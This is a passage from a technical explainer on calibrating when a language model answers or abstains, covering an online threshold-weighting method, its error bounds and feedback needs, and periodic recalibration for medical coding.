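Some methods change the threshold as feedback arrives. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, give each of 1,000 thresholds a weight. For every question, their system draws a threshold at random according to the weights and uses it to either answer or abstain. If the system answers, it receives feedback on whether the answer was correct and adjusts the weights to favour thresholds that accept many answers without exceeding the target error rate.

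A verdict on an accepted answer applies to every threshold at or below the answer's score. If the score is 0.90, the system would have accepted the answer at any threshold up to 0.90. When the system abstains, it needs no verdict, because it would also have abstained at every threshold above the score.

The method doesn't require new questions to resemble old ones. In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4 and a target error rate of 10 percent, the error rate among accepted answers was about 11 percent after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19 percent when the model answered everything. With two question sets mixed throughout a run of 60,000, the error rate was 7.0 percent when the harder set made up a fifth of the questions and 13.8 percent when it made up four fifths. The guarantee covers the whole run, so error rates can differ widely between groups. They were 16 to 21 percent on the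 harder set and 5 to 7 percent on the easier one.

The guarantee is also too loose for strict targets. It limits how far the number of errors can exceed the target. As a share of all questions, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. With 1,000 thresholds and 95 percent confidence, the published formula allows an excess of about 7.5 percentage points after 30,000 questions. Reducing the excess to 1 point would take about 1.7 million questions. The experimental results were much better than this worst case, but an office that needs 99 percent precision could not rely on the formula.

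A bigger obstacle for medical coding is that the method needs to be told whether each accepted code was correct. If a coder has to do this, every accepted code still needs manual review. Lee and colleagues used a smaller language model as the judge in many of their tests. It disagreed with human judgements on 8.3 percent of about 4,300 answers, whereas a coding system with a 97 percent target can be wrong on only 3 percent of the codes it accepts. Rejected insurance claims could also provide feedback, but they arrive late, and a wrong code that the insurer pays for would count as correct.

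Periodic recalibration needs far fewer verdicts. The office takes its audited records, adds the same proportion of deferred records, and chooses the threshold again. Brom and Weigang simulated changing data and found that repeating this choice in every period met the target most often when the model was getting worse. If the sample is too small, automatic acceptance can stop altogether. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a new set of questions with a target error rate of 10 percent, the system accepted no answers with 25 marked examples, 55.9 percent with 100, and 70.4 percent with 500. For 99 percent precision, the office would need at least 299 accepted codes without an error, about a month of audits at 300 a month.
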